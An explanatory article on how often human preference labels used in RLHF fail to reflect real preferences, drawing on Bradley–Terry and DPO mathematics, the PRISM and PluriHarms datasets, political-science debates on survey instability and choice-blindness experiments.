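# How Often Human Preference Labels Fail to Reflect Real Preferences, and What This Does to Reward Models and Safety Training

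## What is preference data, and what makes a label valid?

Preference data are records of people's judgments about language model output. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, but in some projects the person scores a single answer or the request itself. Developers use these records to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which treats each judgment as evidence of what someone prefers. Some judgments are poor evidence. In PRISM, a public dataset of such ratings, one participant typed "Hello" three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" from the same model each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

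Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the case in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* and could think of no preference that would produce those scores. They argue that researchers have put great effort into combining many people's preferences and rather little into checking whether the recorded answers are preferences at all. How much that matters depends on how the answers are produced and how they are used in training.

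### How people produce the labels

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score well.

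The people who judge are annotators, and each recorded judgment is a label. Developers of the best-known models mostly rely on professional annotators, often through specialist vendors. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for about six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches. The buyer and vendor agree on long instructions, which outsiders seldom see. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders who want to check whether labels are valid therefore have to work with a few public datasets, such as PRISM.

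The design of the rating scale affects what a preference label records. A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" has a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had no tie, so annotators who saw no difference still had to pick a side. The researchers then reduced each rating to a choice of A or B before fitting the reward model, so an annotator who saw no difference and marked 5 produced the same label as one who strongly preferred that answer and marked 8. Both answers may also have been wrong, since the annotator only judged which was better. Some projects collect more detail. In a study on its alignment blog, OpenAI had participants rank several answers and then rate six features that an answer might have from −10 to 10, where the sign gave the direction of their preference and the size gave how much they cared.

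*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) presents ratings from 1,500 people in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote their own requests and rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. On the first turn, participants saw up to four answers from different models, and on later turns they saw two answers from the same model. The researchers gave no guidelines on what counts as good because they wanted people's own views. This design matters for the "Hello" case because the participant had no number to remember, had no standard to apply, and may have seen different rival answers each time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise within one person's scores.

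### From labels to a reward model

Most reward models rest on an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score *r*, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

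Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded labels likely. For one pair, with $r_c$ for the chosen answer and $r_r$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the probability of the recorded choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. A training step widens the gap a little. At a gap of 2, the probability would be 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the initial loss would have been 1.17 and the step would have narrowed the gap.

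When the same pair has many labels and 69 in 100 favour A, the gap with the lowest total loss is again 0.8. If 50 in 100 favour A, the gap is zero. In this model, disagreement means that the two responses are close in quality, and no value represents a judge who has no opinion. The fitted gap is therefore the same whether a hundred people split evenly out of conviction or because they tossed coins.

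*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation that is useful for its simple loss, and does not claim that human values are literally a single number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the labels are not ground truth, because people give them under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what the single number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, length, the annotator's culture and the influence of the interface. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, still uses the Bradley–Terry loss to turn the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct into a reward model, in one pass over pairs that people had judged.

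### Training the policy, with or without a reward model

Once the reward model exists, the policy writes answers to a set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, developers look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

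The term after the minus sign penalizes the model for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. No annotator looks at the new answers. The reward model scores them using whatever it learned from the labels, including any errors.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does away with the separate reward model. For any reward *r*, the policy that maximises the expression above has a known form:

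$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair belong to the same request, so the term with Z(x) cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference of the rewards. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

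$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap is about 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The data and the Bradley–Terry assumption are the same as in ordinary RLHF, but each label now trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

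Preference data no longer dominate training as they did when ChatGPT came out. For mathematics and code, developers now often use a program to check the model's answer and reward the model when it is right. Lambert counts this as a separate stage of training. Few such checks exist for safety. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists safety fine-tuning, which teaches a model what to refuse and how to handle sensitive requests, as one use of RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues regard human judgments as still essential there.

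Safety labels take several forms. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which annotators judged answers for harmlessness, and a DeepMind project in which annotators reported whether an answer broke a specific rule, such as a ban on financial advice. In PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset, annotators rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a language model ranks answers by applying written principles that people choose.

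### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if the same person would give it again, which researchers measure as test–retest agreement. It is valid if it measures what the people who wrote the question meant to measure. A label can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, an annotator who always picks the longer answer will agree with herself perfectly on a retest, but her labels will measure length.

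Designers differ in what they want preference labels to measure. Coyne describes three roles for annotators: they can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or decide with some authority because they represent the public. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's early team let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. An annotator who set aside a private opinion to follow the researchers' view would therefore have given OpenAI a valid label but Anthropic an invalid one.

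Instructions often don't tell annotators whose standards to apply. OpenAI's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks that someone with these instructions could hardly know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of those words. This vagueness may be part of why annotators so often disagree.

For Ghafouri and colleagues, a validity failure is a label that does not reflect a preference the annotator holds on the question the designers meant to ask.

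### Four kinds of answer

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, standard RLHF assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth where people differ. Other researchers had already challenged the third assumption, arguing that people hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two using concepts from survey research and psychology, and they sort annotators' answers into four kinds. Each pair or trio of scores in the table comes from one PRISM participant who rated the same exchange more than once.

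| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Example and scores | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it | The reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Drop the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
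| Measurement artifact | The task goes wrong, for instance through a misreading | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47, 1 | Repair the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps one still forming | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63, 85 | Use the label for training |

The score changed in every row, so the researchers had to sort the rows by looking at the content. A reader could defensibly judge the Kanye West reply to be balanced or evasive, and the researchers inferred that a different standard had come to mind each time. The echoed reply was a plain system failure, which the score of 1 reflected but the score of 47 did not. For "Hello", they could not name any preference. That conclusion is a judgment about which preferences are conceivable, and the researchers acknowledge that their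 classification is interpretive.

Ghafouri and colleagues define genuine preferences as those that stay stable over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does, and fit the person's related attitudes. The insurrection rating moved by 22 points, so it does not meet the first criterion, yet they count it as genuine because people hold real views on the topic and both scores were moderate. A genuine preference can therefore move somewhat, as long as it stays broadly the same.

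Researchers cannot tell from a single label which kind it is. In the paper's notation, an annotator's hidden preference on an item is 0, 1 or ∅ (no preference), but the dataset records only the answer given to one wording, at one time, with one order on the screen. An annotator with no preference still has to choose an answer, and the resulting label looks like any other. To tell the cases apart, researchers must ask again. If the annotator answers the identical item differently at a later time, that suggests a non-attitude. If the answer changes with an equivalent wording, that suggests a constructed preference. Most preference datasets contain few repeats of either type.

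### When a consistent annotator is still wrong

Asking annotators to label the same comparison again does not reveal whether they interpret the question differently. Suppose a user writes that he has lost his job, and annotators are asked which of two answers is more helpful. Answer A explains how to claim unemployment benefits, and answer B offers sympathy and asks how he is coping. Annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative pick A both times, and those who take it to mean emotionally supportive pick B both times. Test–retest agreement is perfect, but if the two groups are the same size, the Bradley–Terry fit gives both answers the same score, although no annotator thought them equal.

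Two annotators asked which answer is more helpful may choose differently because one judges how informative the answers are and the other judges how kind they are. Psychometricians call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. The annotators may agree entirely about which answer is more informative and which is kinder. A developer who mistakes their conflicting labels for a difference in values might build a personalised reward model for each group, when it would be better to ask about informativeness and kindness separately. Adding a definition of "helpful" to the instructions may not fix the problem, because the definition will also contain abstract words that annotators can interpret differently.

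Ghafouri and colleagues classify such diverging interpretations as measurement artifacts, a category whose signal they list as "none". That seems too harsh, since their own discussion grants that these annotators express genuine preferences, just about something other than the intended quality. To identify what these annotators were judging, researchers need methods other than repeated labeling. They can test whether an item works differently across groups of annotators, or interview annotators about how they understood the criterion.

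Ghafouri and colleagues left three questions open in the first version of their paper, and they still list them in the version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They ask how much training data reflects genuine preferences, how sensitive models are to labels that do not, and whether validity matters more for value judgments than for factual tasks. They think answering these questions will take larger studies, designed from the start to include repeated and reworded items. The following sections discuss the three questions in this order, with the evidence so far.

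## Does a changed answer mean there was no preference?

An annotator who gives two different answers to the same question may have no preference, or may have one and have misreported it once. Political scientists have argued since 1964 about which is more common, using surveys that put the same questions to the same people months or years apart. The distinction matters for preference data because both explanations can produce the same number of changed answers, but what a developer gains by collecting more labels depends on which is correct.

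### Converse: a stable minority and many coin tosses

The American political scientist Philip Converse started the argument with a survey of the same voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds, the older answers should have predicted less well.

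Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model in which some people hold a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. He tested it on the question he thought most likely to fit, whether government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be a coin-tosser, so their second answer should not help predict their third. The model predicted a correlation of 0 between those two answers for switchers, and Converse found 0.004. People who had not switched should be a mixture of opinion holders and coin-tossers who happened to give the same answer twice. For them the model predicted 0.47, and he found 0.49. He concluded that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. His other questions fitted the model less well, and he attributed this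 to a small group who had genuinely changed their minds.

He also answered the objection that the wording of the questions caused the changed answers. People who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave substantially more stable answers on it than the public as a whole, and the stability of their answers began to approach that of party loyalty. So the same wording apparently worked well enough for people who cared about the subject.

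### Achen: real attitudes, vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, did blame the questions. In his model, people have real attitudes, but the questions and answer categories are vague, so a person may choose a different answer each time even if their attitude hasn't changed. He estimated the size of this error and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's data to it. The model also explains the odd pattern over time. If attitudes are stable and each answer contains a new error, answers given four years apart should be as consistent as answers given two years apart.

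Achen added that respondents differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a public split into experts and people who answer at random. He also noted that Converse had used different wording for politicians because they found the simple questions too hard to answer.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) supported Achen with a different method. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad topic so that errors on single questions would partly cancel. The averages were much more stable than the single answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, reproduced the effect with 475 Americans interviewed in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.43 for a single economic question and 0.61 for an average of four.

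However, as Freeder and colleagues point out, averaging reduces random noise whatever its source. A person who has firm views on taxes but answers at random on health insurance will also look steadier when researchers average her answers on the two issues. The higher correlation doesn't show that she had a view on health insurance.

### Why asking three times is not enough

Suppose annotators compare the same two answers twice and repeat 68% of their choices, a level that researchers have observed in an experiment with repeated comparisons. If Converse is right, a share *s* of the annotators always repeat themselves, and the rest match their earlier choice half the time:

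$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s) = 0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.36$$

So 36% have a stable preference and 64% of the annotators have none. If Achen is right, everyone may have a preference and report it correctly 80% of the time. Two answers then match when both are correct or both are wrong:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

The obvious remedy is to ask again, but a third answer doesn't help.

| Pattern of choices | 36% stable, 64% tossing a coin | Everyone correct 80% of the time |
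|---|---|---|
| Two asked, both the same | 68% | 68% |
| Three asked, all the same | 52% | 52% |
| Four asked, all the same | 44% | 41% |
| Four asked, split three to one | 32% | 44% |
| Four asked, split two to two | 24% | 15% |

Both explanations give 52% because that figure follows from the 68% match rate, regardless of why people change their answers. Three choices between A and B form three pairs, and either all three pairs match or exactly one does. If *q* is the share of people who choose the same answer all three times, the overall share of matching pairs is *q* + (1 − *q*)/3. Setting this to 0.68 gives *q* = 0.52.

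This also weakens Converse's most impressive result. A person with a fixed chance of choosing A, whether 50% or 80%, is as likely to choose A and then B as B and then A. If she switched between the first two interviews, her third choice will therefore match her second half the time. So on a question with two possible answers, Achen's explanation also predicts the zero correlation that Converse found among switchers.

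With four choices, the two explanations begin to predict different results. The predicted shares of people who never change their answer are still close, at 44% and 41%, so a researcher would need about 2,300 annotators to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). The predicted shares who split three to one differ much more, and about 140 annotators would be enough. Both estimates assume that one of the two pure cases is true. A mixture, with some people choosing at random and others making errors at different rates, would be harder to identify.

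### What more labels recover

A developer might collect a very large number of labels on one pair and find that 62% favour answer A. Under Achen's explanation, if everyone's label matches their preference 80% of the time, 70 annotators in 100 prefer A and 30 prefer B, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Under Converse's explanation, 30 in 100 prefer A, 6 prefer B, and the other 64 have no preference and split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model gives A the same lead of 0.49 in both cases. Collecting another million labels would make the 62% more precise but would not help the developer tell which explanation is right.

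If everyone has a preference and the errors are random, the majority label shows what most annotators prefer, and asking one annotator five times and taking her most frequent choice would recover her own preference 94% of the time. If most annotators are instead answering at random, the majority label still reflects what most people with a preference want, but they make up only 36% of annotators. Asking the other 64% again would produce more random answers. Describing the result as what annotators in general want would then be a mistake, and building a personalised reward model for someone in the 64% would be a worse one.

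### Later tests

Researchers have tried to separate the explanations by looking at who changes their answers. If vague questions cause the changes, well-informed and poorly informed people should be about equally unstable. The results were mixed for decades, and Freeder and colleagues think this is because earlier studies measured general political knowledge. In their 1972–76 data, general knowledge made little difference: the correlation between interviews was 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable. They looked instead at whether people knew which candidate was on which side of each issue. The correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four economic issues in both interviews, compared with 0.36, even after averaging, among those who got all four wrong.

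One estimate, based on American and British surveys, is that only 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. This is the best evidence for Converse's side, but it is not conclusive. People careful enough to place the candidates correctly twice may also read the questions more carefully, and so make fewer of the errors Achen had in mind. People with stable views also tend to be those who know their party's positions and agree with them, so an average that recovers only their opinions would mostly reflect this unusual group.

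A Swiss survey interviewed people four times between December 1993 and autumn 1995, which is the number of interviews the arithmetic requires. It asked about six policies to cut pollution from cars. In *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior* (2001), Hill and Kriesi statistically sorted the 669 people with complete answers into three groups. Depending on the policy, 37–58% held a steady opinion, about 40–58% went back and forth, and 2–8% changed their minds once and kept the new opinion. Converse, in his later work, had estimated that 80% of people answered at random.

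Hill and Kriesi argue against Achen that the answers of the unstable group, who went back and forth, varied two to three times as much as those of the steady group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had defined the steady group as people who never switched sides. They have better evidence that the unstable group was not simply answering at random. On promoting electric vehicles, people in this group agreed about 70% of the time and disagreed 24% of the time, whereas random answers would have split about evenly. Their answers looked evenly split only on a large rise in the price of petrol. Hill and Kriesi suggest that these people were ambivalent.

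Researchers can measure how much of the variation in answers is unstable more easily than they can explain the instability. In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan analysed 13 policy questions that Americans answered in January 2014 and again in late February. A left–right dimension accounted for about 14% of the variation in answers, stable personal views that did not follow that dimension for 42%, and instability for 45%. Instability accounted for 38% of the variation among people who knew more about politics and 51% among those who knew less. Because they had only two interviews with each person, they could not tell how much of the instability came from error, answering at random or real changes of mind.

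### Preferences that people build when asked

Converse and Achen both assumed that a person who has an attitude on an issue has only one. Zaller and Feldman (1992) reject this in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They borrow an example from Jennifer Hochschild, who interviewed 28 people at length about equality. One of them, whom she calls Vincent Sartori, had plenty of opinions about whether the government should guarantee incomes but could not decide. He thought that most rich people did not deserve their money, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

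In Zaller and Feldman's theory, most people have conflicting considerations on most issues. When asked a question, they call a few of these to mind, especially any that the interview or recent events have made prominent, and answer on that basis. Suppose four fifths of a person's relevant considerations favour A, and she answers from whichever one comes to mind first. She will choose A 80% of the time and, if asked twice, give the same answer both times 68% of the time. These are the same numbers as in Achen's case, but here the 20% are not mistakes, because she has no single true answer.

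The theory predicts that answers will shift systematically when the context of a question changes. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Random errors cannot explain this gap, since they would have affected both groups alike. A larger sample would only have given a more exact estimate of 37% or 73%, depending on which question came first. The equivalent in preference data is an instruction or screen layout that every annotator sees and that pushes all their labels the same way.

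Psychologists reached a similar view from experiments on choice. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews cases in which people rank the same options differently when asked in two ways that should be equivalent. For example, people may choose A over B but rate B higher when they rate each option. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if the order depends on the method. This matters in practice for RLHF because some projects collect choices and others collect ratings.

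The theory also has limits. In a later reassessment of his 1992 book on public opinion, Zaller still considered this sampling model sound, but he thought the book had understated the force of opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to express in a survey. Some judgments about a chatbot's answer are probably harder to change than an opinion on foreign reporters. When one answer is plainly wrong, most of the considerations that could come to mind will count against it.

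### The annotator who picks A three times in four

There is a reasonable case for training on unstable answers. Economists and psychologists often use random utility models, in which a person's choices vary by chance around a stable average, and the Bradley–Terry model can be read this way. On that reading, an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference for A, with a gap of about 1.1 between the scores of A and B. A reward model that learned this gap would have learned something true about her, and discarding her labels because she sometimes chose B would waste information.

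Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, where answers vary because the annotator weighs legitimate considerations differently at different times. But they object that random utility models do not separate these cases from two others. The first is an annotator with no preference, whose answers can show almost any pattern when there are only a few of them. For example, someone who answers the same question four times by tossing a coin has a one in four chance of picking A exactly three times.

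The other annotator's choices follow something the model should not learn. Suppose she always picks the answer on the left, and A is on the left in 75% of her comparisons. She, too, picks A 75% of the time. Repeating the comparisons in the same proportions would keep producing the 75% figure, but swapping the two sides would expose the problem. A developer who wants to use the random-utility defence therefore has to know which contexts the 75% covers and vary the features of those contexts that should not matter.

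A changed answer to an identical question is weaker evidence of a non-attitude than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, because ambivalence and error also produce changed answers. A greeting is more likely to produce a non-attitude than a question about a public figure, because it gives people fewer considerations to be torn between.

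## How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Few preference datasets contain repeated items, so there is little direct evidence of how often annotators contradict themselves, and some of the most striking figures measure something else.

### The same choice three days later

The cleanest repeat test of choices between chatbot answers comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had themselves asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly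 better".

A person answering at random would match less than half the time. All 75 original judgments favoured one side or the other, but on the repeat people could also answer "about the same", which apparently counted as a mismatch. In the study's main data, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who called ties that often and otherwise chose at random would match her first choice 41% of the time. If every choice is either fixed or random, as Converse supposed, about 46% of the choices were fixed, compared with the 36% calculated for a plain two-way choice.

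Both figures are rough. Allowing only for sampling error, the true repeat rate could be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person supplied several of the 75 choices. If strong and slight preferences were equally repeatable, a gap as large as the one observed between them would still appear by chance about one time in six. The researchers still relied on this gap and tested their reward model only on pairs with a strong preference.

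The pairs were also unusual, because for each person the researchers had picked the 15 out of 100 in which personal information changed the answer most. People may be unsure whether they want a chatbot to bring up their private lives. Some may also have had good reasons to choose differently after three days, such as having already solved the problem they had asked about.

People can be much more consistent about AI text when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each annotator rated three of the pairs again at least 12 items later, with the left and right answers swapped. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their ratings never changed by more than one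 point. Random ratings would have matched about one time in five. The annotators may have remembered some pairs, since the repeats came in the same session, and the study didn't ask which answer they preferred. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the 68% to a general inability to read chatbot answers consistently.

Developers could easily collect larger samples by repeating some tasks during ordinary annotation work. *LLMEval* (2023), a study of methods for evaluating language models, did this with about 2% of tasks. It scored annotators by the share of their answers to a repeated task that matched their most common one, so someone who answered 1, 1, 1 and 0 got 75%. This scale is easy to misread because someone who answered by tossing a coin four times would get 69% on average.

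### What the PRISM figures count

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in existing data for accidental repeats, meaning pairs of similar requests that the same annotator had rated. They measured similarity with a small language model, on a scale where 1 means identical, and required at least 0.9 in PRISM. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. Of the 683 PRISM pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

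Many of the 136 were not contradictions. The requests were identical in 135 of them, but the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the participant was scoring two different answers and may have liked one more. Ghafouri and colleagues also required that the same model had written both answers, which left 44 pairs, with scores that differed by 35 points on average.

The researchers do not report how many identical repeats received consistent scores, so the 44 cannot be converted into a rate. The 44 are pairs of ratings, not people, so the participant who scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 could account for three of them.

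Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into their four kinds of answer:

| Content of the exchange | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and other small talk | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of taste or opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political matters | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
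| Tasks such as writing a story | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

Ghafouri and colleagues examined only pairs that conflicted, so the 57% is a share of inconsistent cases. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

The researchers used the content to choose the category, so the close match between the two is weaker evidence than they suggest that the categories are meaningful. They classed a case as a non-attitude if they could not imagine a preference about the exchange and the reply was clearly good or bad, so small talk was almost bound to end up in that category. The score differences were also similar, averaging 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. One participant scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and then at 15. The researchers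 called this a non-attitude because nothing was wrong with the explanation, but a participant who misread it once, or who had just seen a better one, could have given the same scores.

The paper also gives a much higher figure for PRISM. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of the similar pairs she had rated, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator. That median is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. Both figures could be right if a few unusually consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs, but the median probably comes from a larger set of pairs described in an appendix. In that set, the same 0.9 threshold yields 43,933 pairs from PRISM instead of 683, and 54.9% of them conflict.

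The average gap between scores probably does too. The paper reports it as 23.7 points, in the same row as the 19.9%. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by at least 63 points on average to give 23.7 overall, but the identical repeats differed by only 35.

The appendix does not explain where the extra pairs came from, but PRISM's design suggests that they came from the start of each conversation, when participants scored up to four answers to their opening request. That makes up to six pairs per conversation, or up to about 48,000 pairs across 8,011 conversations. If most of the larger pool is made up of these pairs, a "conflict" usually means that someone gave different scores to different answers, which is what the task called for. The 56.4% figure would then be of almost no use for judging whether annotators contradict themselves.

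### When only the wording changes

No annotator saw the same request twice in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7, which gave them seven pairs of similar requests. The 100 annotators gave 673 pairs of ratings, and in 240 of these pairs (35.7%) the two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

This count, too, includes many answers that the researchers considered correct. They judged that four of the seven pairs differed in substance and should be rated differently. In one pair, the first request is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps on pupils. Across the four pairs, annotators rated the supposedly worse request more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The headline figure includes these cases as inconsistencies, but the appendix classes them as consistent. The main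 text defines "consistent" differently, but its definition cannot be right because it implies that 255 pairs of ratings differed by 16 to 30 points, when only 240 differed by 15 or more.

The other three pairs are the ones that the researchers considered equivalent:

| What both requests ask about | Annotators | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | Annotators who moved more than 30 points |
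|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across these pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. In the most extreme case, an annotator rated one reactor request at 100 and the other at 0. The 16.7% depends heavily on the choice of pairs. It rises to 23% without the Goldman Sachs pair. Almost everyone found both of those requests harmless, although one is about the degrees of senior executives in general and the other is about where the chief executive studied.

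For the app, many people changed their scores a lot but the mean barely moved, which suggests that the changes were random errors that cancelled out. For the reactor, the second wording scored 15 points lower on average, and collecting more labels would not remove that difference. The difference is an error only if the two requests are equivalent. The first is for a rapid increase in reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the second is for maximum power output with the automatic shutdown suppressed. A careful annotator could find the first more clearly malicious. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent checks would help.

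There is also no baseline, since nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice. The 16.7% therefore combines the effect of new wording with whatever change a plain repeat would have produced. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large moves as constructed preferences, but some annotators might have moved 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same, and the data can't distinguish them. In the team's own survey of 15 people, two (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

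Other researchers have reworded the instructions while keeping the material the same. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators scored answers under paraphrased instructions, giving 650 data points. Agreement was 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. So rewording reduces consistency somewhat, but most judgments in these two studies seem to have stayed the same.

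### Choices that researchers secretly swapped

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators by misleading them about what they had chosen. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer by itself on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

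Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

The 91% measures how often participants did not say that the answer was different from the one they had picked, which is not quite the same as how often they failed to notice. Criticising the answer's quality did not count as noticing the swap. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

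Wu also had language models compare each written justification with the two answers, and checked the classifications by hand. Of the 200 justifications, 69 fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, 42 fitted the swapped answer, 71 were too vague to tell, and the remaining 18 were the objections. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed her an answer that called Lucifer himself a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

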